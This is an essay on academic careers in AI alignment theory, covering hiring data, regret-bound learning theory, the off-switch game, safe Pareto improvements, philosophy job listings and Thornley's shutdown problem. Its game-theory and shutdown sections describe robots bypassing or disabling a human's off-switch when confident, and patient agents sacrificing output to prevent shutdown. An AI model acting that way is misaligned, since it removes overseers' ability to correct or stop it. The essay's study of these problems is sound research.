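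### University, adviser and topic

A candidate's university and adviser could matter so much that her thesis topic hardly makes a difference. There is good evidence that at least the university matters a great deal.

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Of the professors with American doctorates, 80 per cent had trained at about a fifth of the universities, and 13.8 per cent had trained at one of five (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford). Only 13 per cent of those in mathematics and computing, and 12 per cent in the humanities, worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. *Quantifying and Documenting Inequity in PhD-granting Mathematical Sciences Departments* (2023)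 describes a later study that partly replicated these results for mathematicians.

In the study by Wapman and colleagues, a department has high prestige if other high-prestige departments hire its graduates. Some hierarchy would appear in such a ranking even if departments hired at random, so they also shuffled the hires, keeping the number of people each university placed and hired the same. The real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields.

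The best students may simply go to famous universities, so this does not prove that a famous university gets people jobs. Daniel Larremore, who co-wrote the study, told *Physics Magazine* that a system based on merit would also result in some universities training more professors than others. The data also leave out unsuccessful candidates, so they do not show what proportion of each university's graduates found posts. Wapman and colleagues warn against using the data to predict individual careers.

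The data also included the university each professor had attended, but not the department. This matters for a subject as specialised as alignment theory. A committee hiring a decision theorist will care what Irvine's logicians and philosophers of science think of Herrmann, and may care much less about Irvine's overall standing.

Even with these reservations, the university that awarded the doctorate probably matters more than the thesis topic. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 40 per cent of new professors came from the top tenth of universities in their subfield, and 61 per cent from the top fifth. A wide-ranging thesis had a smaller effect, though some of it remained after they controlled for the rank of the doctoral university and characteristics of the adviser. On this evidence, Dennis, with a doctorate from Berkeley, would have better odds of being hired than Turner, with one from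 Oregon State, even if they had written the same thesis.

Thesis topic may still determine whether a particular department wants a candidate. A degree from Berkeley helps in the first screening almost anywhere, but a department that wants a computer security specialist will not hire someone who proves theorems about shutdown just because they have one.

Nobody has separated the adviser's effect on hiring from the topic's. This would be hard to do because the adviser often shapes the topic, writes the most important letter and introduces the student to people who later sit on committees. Comparing students of the same adviser would help, but few advisers are likely to have supervised enough theses on both alignment and mainstream subjects.

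## Framing the thesis as learning theory or game theory

Computer scientists who have never heard of corrigibility often know what a regret bound or an equilibrium is. Some alignment theorists therefore frame their work as part of an established discipline, stating alignment problems in its terms, using its methods and publishing in its venues.

The researcher begins with an alignment question, such as why a machine would let anyone switch it off, and looks for the nearest formal problem that a discipline already accepts. She proves a result that would interest specialists who have no worries about AI, and submits it to their conferences or journals. She explains the alignment motive in the introduction or a later chapter of the thesis. Choosing the formal problem is usually the hardest part, because the version specialists like best may leave out what made the question matter for alignment.

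### From embedded agency to a regret bound

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate in a certain technical sense. No program can approximate AIXI itself in that sense, so, as *Embedded universal predictive intelligence* points out, AIXI's hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI.

Real agents have the same trouble for simpler reasons. They are too small to model their whole world, and they get stuck when they try to model each other. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, a survey of her research programme, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice simulating Bob, who is simulating Alice, so Alice's simulation never finishes.

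Learning theorists also worry about this situation, which they call "nonrealizability". *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), a paper on making repeated choices under uncertainty, starts from the observation that the truth rarely lies within the class of models a theory assumes. *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026) is an economics paper on how to choose statistical methods when the model may be wrong. An alignment theorist who works on nonrealizability does not have to persuade learning theorists or economists that the problem exists.

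The usual measure of performance in this field is regret, the amount a learner loses by not knowing the best choice from the start. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers 1,000 times, and the better lever gives an average reward of 0.7. Always choosing that lever would yield 700 on average, so an agent that collects 650 has a regret of 50. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to try both levers to find out which is better. But a good algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret grows with the square root of that number, 100 times as many rounds bring ten times the regret, and the average regret per round falls to a tenth.

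The traditional guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) assume much less. Their models give a set of probability distributions for each action rather than just one, which statisticians call imprecise probability. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Nature may pick a different member in each round, even in response to what the agent has done. A model might specify only that a lever pays at least 0.7 on average. Such a model can be true even if the world is far too complicated for the agent to describe. In one of their examples, a household robot could use ordinary probabilities to predict furniture and sets of distributions to predict people.

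Regret needs a new definition, because the best choice no longer has a fixed value. For each action, the model implies a worst possible average reward. The highest of these worst cases, v, is the average reward an agent could guarantee itself if it knew the model was true. Regret over T rounds is then T × v minus the agent's expected total reward, calculated for the least favourable world that fits the model. With the lever above, the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is still 700. If the lever averages 0.8 and the agent collects 780, it has beaten the benchmark. The question of how to act in a world one can't fully model then becomes how slowly regret can grow.

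Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary models. It measures the conflict between getting reward and learning. A sensible agent picks actions that either bring high reward or help it tell rival models apart, and the coefficient is high when neither kind of action is available. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the models become harder to distinguish, and the agent can predict well enough, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

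The predictions come from a betting market much like the one in logical induction. Each model has a bettor with some money, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds stayed badly wrong, the bettor for a true model would keep winning until it had more than all the money, which is impossible. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the agent's reward, so the agent can't stay too optimistic for long.

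They then applied the method to two problems that other learning theorists would recognise. In the first, an agent learns over many separate episodes in a partly unpredictable environment. The best earlier bound on regret grew with the number of episodes to the power of two-thirds, while theirs grows with the square root. Ignoring other terms, the bound for a million episodes would be 1,000 instead of 10,000. In the second, their bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the problem, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with the square of that number.

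Appel and Kosoy published these results at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of the field's leading venues. Their introduction mentions robots, self-driving cars and share portfolios, but not alignment. The closest they come to hinting at it is thanking MIRI, among other funders, in the acknowledgements. The forum post announcing the paper is titled *Paper Infra Bayesian Decision Estimation Theory* and calls the published title the "official title". It also says the work grew out of thinking about logical uncertainty. "Infra-Bayesianism" is Kosoy and Appel's name for their wider theory, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lists embedded agency among its possible applications.

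Kosoy discussed the theory on the podcast AXRP (2021) four years before the COLT paper. A doctoral student who starts with a new idea in alignment theory can't count on publishing it in a leading venue before she has to apply for jobs. It may be quicker to start from a problem the discipline already studies, as Kosoy seems to have done with "ambiguous online learning", a variant of a standard prediction problem in which the learner may give several answers at once.

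### What the regret bound leaves out

Besides nonrealizability, Kosoy's survey covers the problem of traps, which are mistakes that an agent can never undo. Suppose that in one possible world the left door leads to permanent ruin and the right door to permanent success, and that in another the doors are swapped. No agent can be sure of low regret in both worlds, because it has to open a door to find out which one it is in. Appel and Kosoy's models avoid this problem because the same guarantee holds in every round, whatever the agent did earlier. An agent can make an irreversible mistake within an episode, but it gets a fresh start in the next one.

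Their agent also knows how to calculate its reward from what it does and sees, whereas much of alignment theory is about what happens when people can't write the reward down correctly. Kosoy adds that people care about things they never observe, such as how many others have malaria, which rewards of the usual kind do not cover. The result also doesn't account for limited computing power, one of the main reasons for studying embedded agents. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient.

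*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) stays closer to the original problem. Its agent faces an endless series of choices and can't do every relevant calculation. In one example, the agent can choose either a certain 60 cents or a dollar that is paid only if a very remote binary digit of pi is 1. Standard decision theory recommends working out the digit, which is probably not feasible. Most people would take the 60 cents, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why this is rational.

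Oesterheld and colleagues use another example to explain why they reject regret as the test of rationality. An agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option that pays 50 cents and a risky one that pays a dollar if the agent's own program would choose the safe option, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always plays safe could have had a dollar each time, while one that always takes the risk gets nothing when it could have had 50 cents. Both miss out on 50 cents a round, so regret in the traditional sense grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent can avoid this by choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality requires randomness. They add that keeping regret low can even mean earning as little as possible.

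In this theory, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must not keep expecting more than it gets. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing its recommendations. It can keep rejecting them only if the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that keeps growing. An agent that follows these rules learns to take the safe 50 cents and eventually treats unpredictable digits of pi as even bets.

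All this happens only in the long run, with no bound on how long it takes. A learning theorist would probably see this as a serious weakness. The paper appeared at TARK, the conference that had accepted the short paper on logical induction, and it openly discusses self-reference and cites "Embedded Agency". The paper may matter more to a game theorist or a philosopher, partly because it shows that two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard theory predicts that each will betray the other. But the paper's theory allows many other outcomes and does not predict which one the agents will reach.

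Some work on AIXI is even less accessible to outsiders. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes several attempts to make AIXI part of its own world. One, "reflective AIXI", can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power. Kosoy objects that all the agents in its world would have to rely on the same imaginary device for answering questions that computers can't, as if one designer had coordinated them. "Embedded universal predictive intelligence" calls itself a framework for multi-agent learning in its subtitle. Multi-agent learning already has its own researchers and conferences, so a committee would find the paper easier to place.

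Framing the thesis as learning theory lets a candidate apply for jobs in both theory and machine learning, which computing departments often advertise separately. Statistics, operations research and electrical engineering departments also hire people who prove regret bounds, though pure mathematics departments are less likely to. Alignment theorists look for much the same skills. In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, Kosoy describes the typical candidate as having a doctorate in theoretical computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics.

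Framing makes a thesis easier to recognise, but a candidate who presents herself as a learning theorist will compete with people who have spent their whole doctorates on learning theory, and her bounds have to be good by their standards. Appel and Kosoy, for example, improved on the best known results for two existing problems. The candidate also has to learn two literatures. Kosoy's *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* includes technical papers on reinforcement learning as well as work on agent foundations.

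### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used game theory to restate the shutdown problem. In *The Off-Switch Game*, presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2017, a robot moves first, and a human can switch it off. The robot can switch itself off, take an action immediately and bypass the human's switch, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

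Both players receive a payoff equal to the action's value to the human, or zero if the robot is off. Only the human knows this value. Suppose the robot finds a pile of old papers while tidying a study. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 3, and a 40 per cent chance that the human needs them, in which case throwing them out is worth −2.

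| Robot's move | Papers are rubbish (60%) | Human needs them (40%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them out at once | 3 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and waits | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |

Waiting is best because the human presses the switch only when the action would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational person's expected result worse.

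The result depends on the human choosing well. If she sometimes makes the wrong decision, and is equally likely to do so whether or not the papers are rubbish, the expected payoff from waiting falls from 1.8 by 0.026 for every percentage point of error. Once her error rate passes about 31 per cent, the robot does better by throwing the papers out without asking. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the papers are rubbish. It is about 3 per cent if the robot is 95 per cent sure, and zero if it is completely sure.

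This may sometimes be what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong will also ignore a sensible adult. Designers can't solve this simply by making robots less certain, because a robot with little idea of what people want is not much use.

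The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. Soares and colleagues were worried about a machine with a mistaken goal, and giving it the right one is a large part of the alignment problem. The human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Philosophers have raised further objections.

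Even so, other researchers have built on the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in a series linked to MIRI, solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who can't see everything. It cites Carey's 2018 paper "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", whose title refers to the broader class of games that includes the off-switch game.

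Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their introduction with the risks of misbehaving AI and quote Alan Turing on turning off the power. A major general AI conference still published their work, which shows that a paper can state its alignment motive on the first page and satisfy the referees there. "Corrigibility" had appeared at a workshop, but the comparison is not quite fair, because that paper mostly reported failures and the later one offered a partial solution.

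A thesis on the game suits posts in artificial intelligence, especially in human–robot interaction and multi-agent systems. The game also resembles a standard problem in economics, how an employer can get an employee to act in the employer's interest, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the similarity.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Alignment researchers also worry that AI systems working for different people could threaten or fight each other. One early idea was to give a machine a "surrogate goal", an extra goal that matters little to its owner, in the hope that threats will target that goal instead of the important ones. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer turned a related idea into a problem about delegation in "Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing" (2022).

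A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

For example, suppose two companies each send a program to negotiate over a market. Each program can make an aggressive demand or yield. The table lists the first company's payoff first.

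| | Second yields | Second demands |
|---|---|---|
| **First yields** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **First demands** | 4, 0 | −6, −6 |

The owners can't predict what the programs will do, but they can agree that a clash will lead to a small fine, costing each company 1, instead of a price war costing each of them 6. They also tell the programs to behave exactly as if a clash still cost 6. The only outcome whose value changes is the clash, which becomes less harmful. Neither owner can lose by agreeing, and they don't need to know how likely a clash was.

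This works only if the programs play the new game as they would have played the old one. Suppose instead that they respond to the true cost, and that both choose at random in the proportions game theorists would predict. When a clash costs 6, each program makes the demand a quarter of the time, and each company earns 1.5 on average. When a clash costs 1, each makes the demand two-thirds of the time, and the average falls to about 0.67, so the agreement has made both companies worse off. If the programs follow their instructions, the average rises to about 1.8.

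The owners therefore need programs that follow instructions, which assumes a solution to much of the alignment problem. Each owner must also be able to trust the other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) addresses this need for trust by studying commitments that others can check afterwards, and keeps essentially the same assumptions about how delegates play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continue the series. A student who joins such a series has earlier results to build on and a few people who can referee her work, though Oesterheld is an author of many of the papers so far.

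This subject fits artificial intelligence posts in computing departments, where game theory and multi-agent systems are well established. Economics is a more speculative option. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) sets out questions about AI agents that economists are well placed to answer. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, invites work that uses ideas from economic theory. But economics departments mostly hire people with doctorates in economics, and interest in the subject may not change that. A business school may be a better prospect for a computer scientist who works on strategic behaviour. Wills left business school posts out of his count, so they would add to the computing total.

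### Whether framing distorts the research

Framing a thesis this way may pull research towards what researchers can publish and away from the original problem. The examples above give this objection some support. Appel and Kosoy's theorem assumes a known reward, the off-switch game assumes a well-meaning robot, and safe Pareto improvements assume obedient programs. Each assumption makes the mathematics manageable by setting aside a difficult part of alignment. A young academic may then have good career reasons to spend years tightening a bound instead of trying to remove the assumption.

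Oesterheld and colleagues make a narrower version of the objection. They refuse to use regret, the accepted measure, because they think it gives the wrong answer for the agents they care about, even though results about regret are easier to publish. Kosoy guards against the wider problem in a job advertisement. The successful candidate will write for academic or informal venues, but the employer will judge the work by its estimated effect on AI risk, not by the usual academic measures.

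Kosoy worries less about whether each problem is relevant. She argues that any fundamental question about intelligent agents matters for alignment, because people can't safely build what they don't understand. If she is right, drifting from one such question to another does little harm. But almost any theorem about agents would pass this test, so it doesn't help a student decide which theorems are worth several years of work.

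Defenders of framing can reply that formal standards expose mistakes, as they did in the comments on Kosoy's survey. She had conjectured, roughly, that an agent's best behaviour reveals its goals. One reader suggested changing the goals only for situations the agent never gets into, which would leave its behaviour the same, and was told that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". Another reader claimed to have found an error in a different statement, but withdrew the claim after a reply showed that his counterexample didn't work. An informal essay about goals and behaviour would have been much harder to refute in a few lines.

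All of this happened on a forum, so it is a stronger argument for precise mathematics than for academic publication. Conference referees may still add something, since they are less likely than forum readers to share the author's views about AI.

Framing can also bring in researchers who would otherwise never work on alignment. *Alignment problems for economists* proposes problems that economists could tackle without learning machine learning first. AISI similarly organised its priorities as "discipline-specific questions", according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. Its fund for this work is worth over £15 million. One question in AISI's *Learning Theory*, drawn partly from Kosoy's survey, is whether anyone can find a practical version of AIXI's preference for simple explanations, with guarantees that apply to agents people could actually run. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at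 Boston University who advises the project, argues in a statement published by UK AISI that provable guarantees are the right aim for systems that may search for weaknesses in any solution.

Funding and invitations do not show that many researchers have joined the field. A later comment on Kosoy's survey reports that there are still more problems ready to work on than people to work on them. A paper that never mentions alignment may also fail to recruit anyone, even if many people read it. A learning theorist might improve the COLT paper's bounds without ever hearing about traps or about rewards that nobody can write down.

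A thesis has more room than a conference paper to explain how a theorem relates to alignment. A student could publish her theorem as learning theory, then write a thesis chapter on its relevance to alignment, its assumptions and what would happen if they were false. Specialists could judge the theorem without reading that chapter, and an employer who cares about alignment could start with the chapter.

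## Framing the thesis as philosophy

An alignment theorist can also present her work as decision theory, the study of rational choice, and apply to philosophy departments. These departments now regularly advertise for someone to work on AI, which they hardly ever did thirteen years ago, but many of them want an ethicist. In the autumn of 2026, the main job site for philosophers listed about 18 AI posts that would have suited a decision theorist.

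### How fast the demand has grown

*AI in the philosophy job market* (Lassiter 2026) covers advertisements posted since 2013 on PhilJobs, the main English-language site for academic jobs in philosophy. The philosopher Charles Lassiter used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to search them for mentions of AI and related terms such as "machine learning", "neural networks" and "robotics". The share of jobs that mentioned AI among the specialisations rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025.

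After checking samples of the results, Lassiter estimates that about 11 per cent of the advertisements he counted have little to do with AI, most of them from before 2019. He also thinks he missed between 100 and 280 over the whole period, such as those that mentioned "algorithmic fairness" but never used the word AI. He treats the figure for any single year as uncertain by 10 to 15 per cent, which would put the 2025 share between 14 and 18 per cent. If he counted fewer than about 900 AI advertisements in all, he missed at least as many as he wrongly included, so his figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

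As in computing, a rising share doesn't always mean more jobs. In *AI and the job market for philosophers*, a blog post about Lassiter's figures, Nate Meyvis (2026) points out that the AI share rose between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer jobs overall, not because there were more in AI. The share fell for a time after 2020. Lassiter says the number of AI posts held steady then, but departments advertised more jobs of other kinds as they recovered from the pandemic.

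Brian Leiter put the current share at more than 20 per cent in *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge as you thought it was* (2026), a post on his widely read philosophy blog, Leiter Reports. That seems to be Lassiter's figure for the first months of 2026, which may not hold for the full year. Leiter expects many weak appointments because few philosophers have any expertise in AI. Meyvis disagrees, arguing that hardly anyone has the full range of expertise and that philosophers have often done useful work on questions nobody yet understood. If Leiter is right about the shortage, it should help candidates who have spent five years on a thesis about AI. But a department without an AI expert will also have trouble judging which applicants have that expertise.

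More than half of the AI posts since 2015 have been junior ones. Lassiter counts postdocs and other fixed-term jobs as junior, along with tenure-track jobs. 2016 was the last full year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones. He takes this as a sign that departments see AI as a long-term investment.

The United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong stand out for AI hiring, but the ranking partly reflects where universities advertise. Many universities outside the English-speaking world use national systems that Lassiter did not search, so his percentages are of little use to a candidate who wants a post in Germany or France. One reader suggested that he add Philos-L, a philosophy mailing list, to his sources.

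### What departments want

An advertisement that mentions AI may be of no use to a decision theorist. PhilJobs had 211 active listings on 10 November 2026, in the middle of the American hiring season. Of these, 37 (18 per cent) named AI in the job title, the AOS or the other areas where the department wanted some competence, usually for teaching. This is close to the share Lassiter found for 2025, although he searched for a wider range of terms. The table sorts the 37 listings by what else the department asked for.

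| What the department wanted | Listings |
|---|---|
| AI ethics, or AI together with ethics or values | 16 |
| One of several areas, with both AI and ethics among them | 6 |
| Philosophy of AI, with no mention of ethics, open to new doctorates | 9 |
| Something else, such as a senior professor or the director of an institute | 6 |

A decision theorist could reasonably apply for the 15 posts in the second and third rows. Ten were tenure-track, four were postdocs, and one had an open contract type. This sorting is based on only a line or two about each job, so a few of the 15 may be meant for ethicists.

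The list also leaves out posts that had already closed. On 16 October, PhilJobs listed six more AI posts that were no longer listed on 10 November. Three of them would have suited a decision theorist, including a permanent post in the philosophy of computer science or AI. That brings the autumn total to at least 18.

None of the 37 listings had the word "alignment" in its title or its lists of areas, though one tenure-track listing asked for "AI Ethics or Safety". By 12 November, PhilJobs had added a postdoc whose areas included "AI Safety & Governance". It was in Embedded EthiCS, a kind of programme in which philosophers teach ethics within computing courses. The only one of the 37 to name decision theory was a postdoc at the University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative, which listed it last, after the philosophy of AI, the philosophy of mind and ethics.

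AI appeared in 26 of about 93 tenure-track listings, or 28 per cent, but in only 7 of about 79 fixed-term ones. This supports Lassiter's view that departments are planning for the long term. It also means that a philosopher who can't claim any knowledge of AI can't compete for a fair number of tenure-track philosophy jobs.

Some readers of Lassiter's analysis on the blog Daily Nous found this depressing. One compared AI to a Wal-Mart that moves into a small town and swallows the family shops. Another advised candidates from other areas to "throw a bone" to AI in a publication or two for their applications, and to return to their real interests once they had the job. If many people take this advice, an alignment theorist will compete with people who are better known as philosophers and also have a paper on AI. Nobody will doubt that she works on AI, but a committee may wonder whether she is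 a philosopher.

The demand does favour her in one respect, because decision theory belongs firmly to analytic philosophy. Only about 14 per cent of the AI advertisements also mention the philosophy of technology, a field with roots in phenomenology and critical theory, and Lassiter complains that departments are ignoring historical and non-analytic traditions.

A decision theorist can also apply for posts that have nothing to do with AI, but there are not many of these either. On 10 November, six ordinary tenure-track listings named no speciality. Others were in philosophy of science or epistemology, which would suit someone like Herrmann. PhilJobs listings in late April included three fixed-term posts: a postdoc in philosophy of science, formal epistemology and decision theory; a research fellowship open to philosophers, decision scientists and statisticians; and a postdoc on provability.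 The last might suit someone working on the puzzle of the two banknotes, since provability is the area of logic that Löb's theorem belongs to.

Decision theory was already a small job market before the AI boom. Lassiter reports in *AOS for 2022 2023 primary job cycle* that it drew fewer advertisements that season than the philosophy of technology, even though PhilJobs had a category for decision theory and none for the philosophy of technology. A candidate with a thesis like Herrmann's will probably find more openings if she calls herself a philosopher of AI who uses decision theory than if she calls herself a decision theorist interested in AI. But the description has to be true, and a committee will look for publications that support it.

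### The shutdown problem as a puzzle about preferences

The shutdown problem shows how alignment work can be written for philosophers. Soares and colleagues presented the problem at a workshop in 2015. Elliott Thornley (2024) then proved three theorems about it in *The shutdown problem*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, a well-regarded general philosophy journal. He changed the paper's subtitle from "Three Theorems" to "an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists", which names the readers he wanted.

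Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last two requirements are the hardest to reconcile, because an agent that pursues goals competently has preferences about what happens, and those tend to give it a preference about whether the button is pressed.

In a simplified version of the conflict, a warehouse robot can pack 100 boxes, pack 90 boxes or shut down. To be useful, it must prefer packing 100 boxes to packing 90. To leave its shutdown button alone, it apparently has to be indifferent between packing 100 boxes and shutting down, because preferring to pack would give it a reason to prevent a press and preferring to shut down would give it a reason to cause one. For the same reason, it has to be indifferent between packing 90 boxes and shutting down. But if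 packing 100 boxes and packing 90 are both exactly as good as shutting down, they are exactly as good as each other, and the robot has no reason to pack more. To be useful, it must therefore have a preference about whether the button is pressed in at least one of the two cases.

Thornley's theorems suggest that an agent's preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would be strong enough to matter. Agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

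*The Shutdown Problem* adds, in the abstract of another version, that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. For example, suppose the robot's work is worth one unit a day while it runs, and it values each day at 90 per cent of the day before. All its future work is then worth 10 units today, so it would give up nearly 10 days' output to avoid an immediate shutdown. If it values each day at 99 per cent, it would give up nearly 100. Designers can't easily avoid this by building impatient machines, because a machine that gives little weight to next month's work is no good for a project that takes a year.

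Philosophers have argued about the assumptions behind this conflict for decades. The argument about the boxes assumes that the robot's preferences are complete, which means that for any two outcomes the robot either prefers one or is indifferent. People's preferences often seem incomplete. A woman who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers her another £100 a year. If she were indifferent, the extra money should settle the matter, so she seems neither to prefer one career nor to be indifferent between them.

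A robot could be like her. It could prefer packing 100 boxes to packing 90, but have no preference between doing either and shutting down. Then it would work hard and might still leave the shutdown button alone. Decision theorists have a standard objection to such preferences. Suppose the robot is about to pack 100 boxes, and someone offers to shut it down instead. Having no preference, it accepts. Then someone offers to let it pack 90 boxes instead of shutting down, and it accepts again. It has ended up with an outcome it thinks is worse than the one it started with. One reply is that the robot could follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Philosophers are interested in questions like whether an agent that needs such a rule is fully rational.

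This makes the topic good for a job talk. It also makes the work publishable, since referees can judge the argument by the standards of their own field. The journal abstract is slightly more cautious than the other version, with theorems that "suggest" rather than "show" what such agents will do.

A student can present her thesis as a contribution to a debate already in the journals, such as the one in which Thorstad replied to Thornley, whether or not she agrees with Thorstad. Because the problem is already in print, an editor can find referees who know it. *The Off-Switch Game* offers a similar opportunity, because the robot's reason for waiting depends on the value of free information, and philosophers have long disputed when an agent should want more free information.

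Framing the problem as philosophy, like framing it as learning theory, leaves something out. The argument about the boxes applies to agents with stable preferences over outcomes, but it can't establish whether a trained model has such preferences. A philosopher can leave that question to others, but an employer who cares about alignment may want it answered.

### Philosophy as a hedge

Philosophy jobs are a poor fallback for a student who is writing an alignment thesis for a doctorate in computing. Most philosophy departments expect a doctorate in philosophy or a closely related field, and they will want her to teach introductory courses that she may never have taken. She would also have to publish in philosophy journals, which means knowing what philosophers have written about completeness or the value of information. Learning that literature could easily take a year or two of a doctorate.

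Two of the 211 listings were exceptions. In one, on the November list, the employer gave priority to postdoc candidates with a background in computer science and asked for some competence in ethics. The other was for a tenure-track post covering all areas of information science, including the philosophy and ethics of AI. A computing graduate might have a chance at posts like these, but there are too few to rely on.

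The hedge works better for a philosophy student who chooses an alignment topic such as shutdown or embedded agency. She can apply for any post open to decision theorists, and for AI posts as well. She gives up little as long as her chapters would interest philosophers who don't care about AI, as those in Herrmann's thesis easily would.

Her odds are still not good. PhilJobs' running total of jobs rose by only 490 between late April and 12 November 2026, across every rank and speciality, including doctoral places and senior chairs. The 18 or so AI posts that would suit her are also open to philosophers of mind, language and science, and to anyone who has taken the advice to publish a paper on AI. Several of the posts may go to people who already have a job elsewhere.

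Ethicists also have an advantage in data on recent graduates. Carolyn Dicey Jennings, a philosopher at the University of California, Merced, analyzed the placements of people who earned doctorates between 2021 and 2026, as reported in Daily Nous's *Placement & AOS*. The 1,125 who worked on value theory or the history and traditions of philosophy were more likely to have permanent academic posts than the 864 who worked in the discipline's other main areas. Those areas include epistemology, philosophy of mind, logic and philosophy of science, so a decision theorist would most likely be in the second group.

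Older figures looked better for technical philosophers. According to Jennings and Dayer, a 2015 report found that the odds of a permanent post were 95 per cent higher for people in science, logic and mathematics than for those in language, epistemology, metaphysics and mind. If someone in the second group had a 40 per cent chance, a similar person in the first would have had about a 57 per cent chance. The newer analysis doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it combines the two groups. Logicians and philosophers of science may still do better than metaphysicians while the combined group does worse than ethicists. Neither result shows that choosing a particular speciality improves anyone's chances of getting a job.

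A decision theorist could qualify for some of the 16 posts in the first row of the table by learning to teach AI ethics, particularly the posts where teaching matters most. A commenter on Daily Nous had heard from a senior philosopher in Britain whose department wanted to hire in AI because students were asking for a course on it. Someone who has published on shutdown can offer that course and make it more technical than most. But where the AOS is AI ethics, the department wants research in ethics, and it will prefer applicants who have published for years on fairness, privacy or responsibility to someone who has written about incomplete preferences.

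The demand may also not last. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably apply for jobs in about 2031. By then many of the departments now advertising will have hired a philosopher of AI, who could stay for 30 years, and few departments are large enough to want a second. But another commenter on Daily Nous expects even a short boom to change the field for a long time, because the people hired in it will publish on AI and train students who do the same. That would give an alignment theorist more colleagues and better-informed referees, but also more competitors.

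## The growth of AI-safety faculty hiring from 2023 to 2025

More professors now declare an interest in AI safety than in early 2024, but few of the AI-safety posts that universities advertise would suit an alignment theorist. Most are for people who work on security, language models or the physical safety of machines such as self-driving vehicles.

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI-safety faculty posts. A public list of professors interested in the subject and the job advertisements still online give some idea of the growth, but they are weaker evidence than a count.

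### Professors who work on safety

The closest thing to a census of AI-safety faculty is the *AI Existential Safety Community*, a list of researchers kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that opposes the development of dangerous AI. The list included 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 63 in September 2026, an increase of 85 per cent.

Faculty numbers in computing grew far more slowly. In CRA's fixed group of North American departments, the number of assistant professors rose by 20.2 per cent in the five years to 2025, but fell in the final year.

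But a professor can join FLI's list without changing jobs. FLI encourages applications from professors who want funding for their graduate students or postdocs, so some of the growth may reflect interest in the money. Of the 29 newcomers, 14 are assistant professors. Others, such as Elad Hazan at Princeton and Philip Torr at Oxford, are full professors, who are more likely to have become interested in safety than to have changed universities because of it. Even the assistant professors may have been hired for other work, or before April 2024. It is therefore hard to tell from the list whether universities have made five safety appointments since then or 15.

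The list is unreliable in other ways too. All 34 original members were still on it in 2026, although a few people in a group that size would normally have retired or joined a company by then, so FLI probably doesn't remove everyone who leaves. The list also omits professors who never applied, and there may be many of them. Its members work in a wide range of subjects, and include a professor of ethics, law and AI at Pavia and a visiting professor at a law school in San Francisco.

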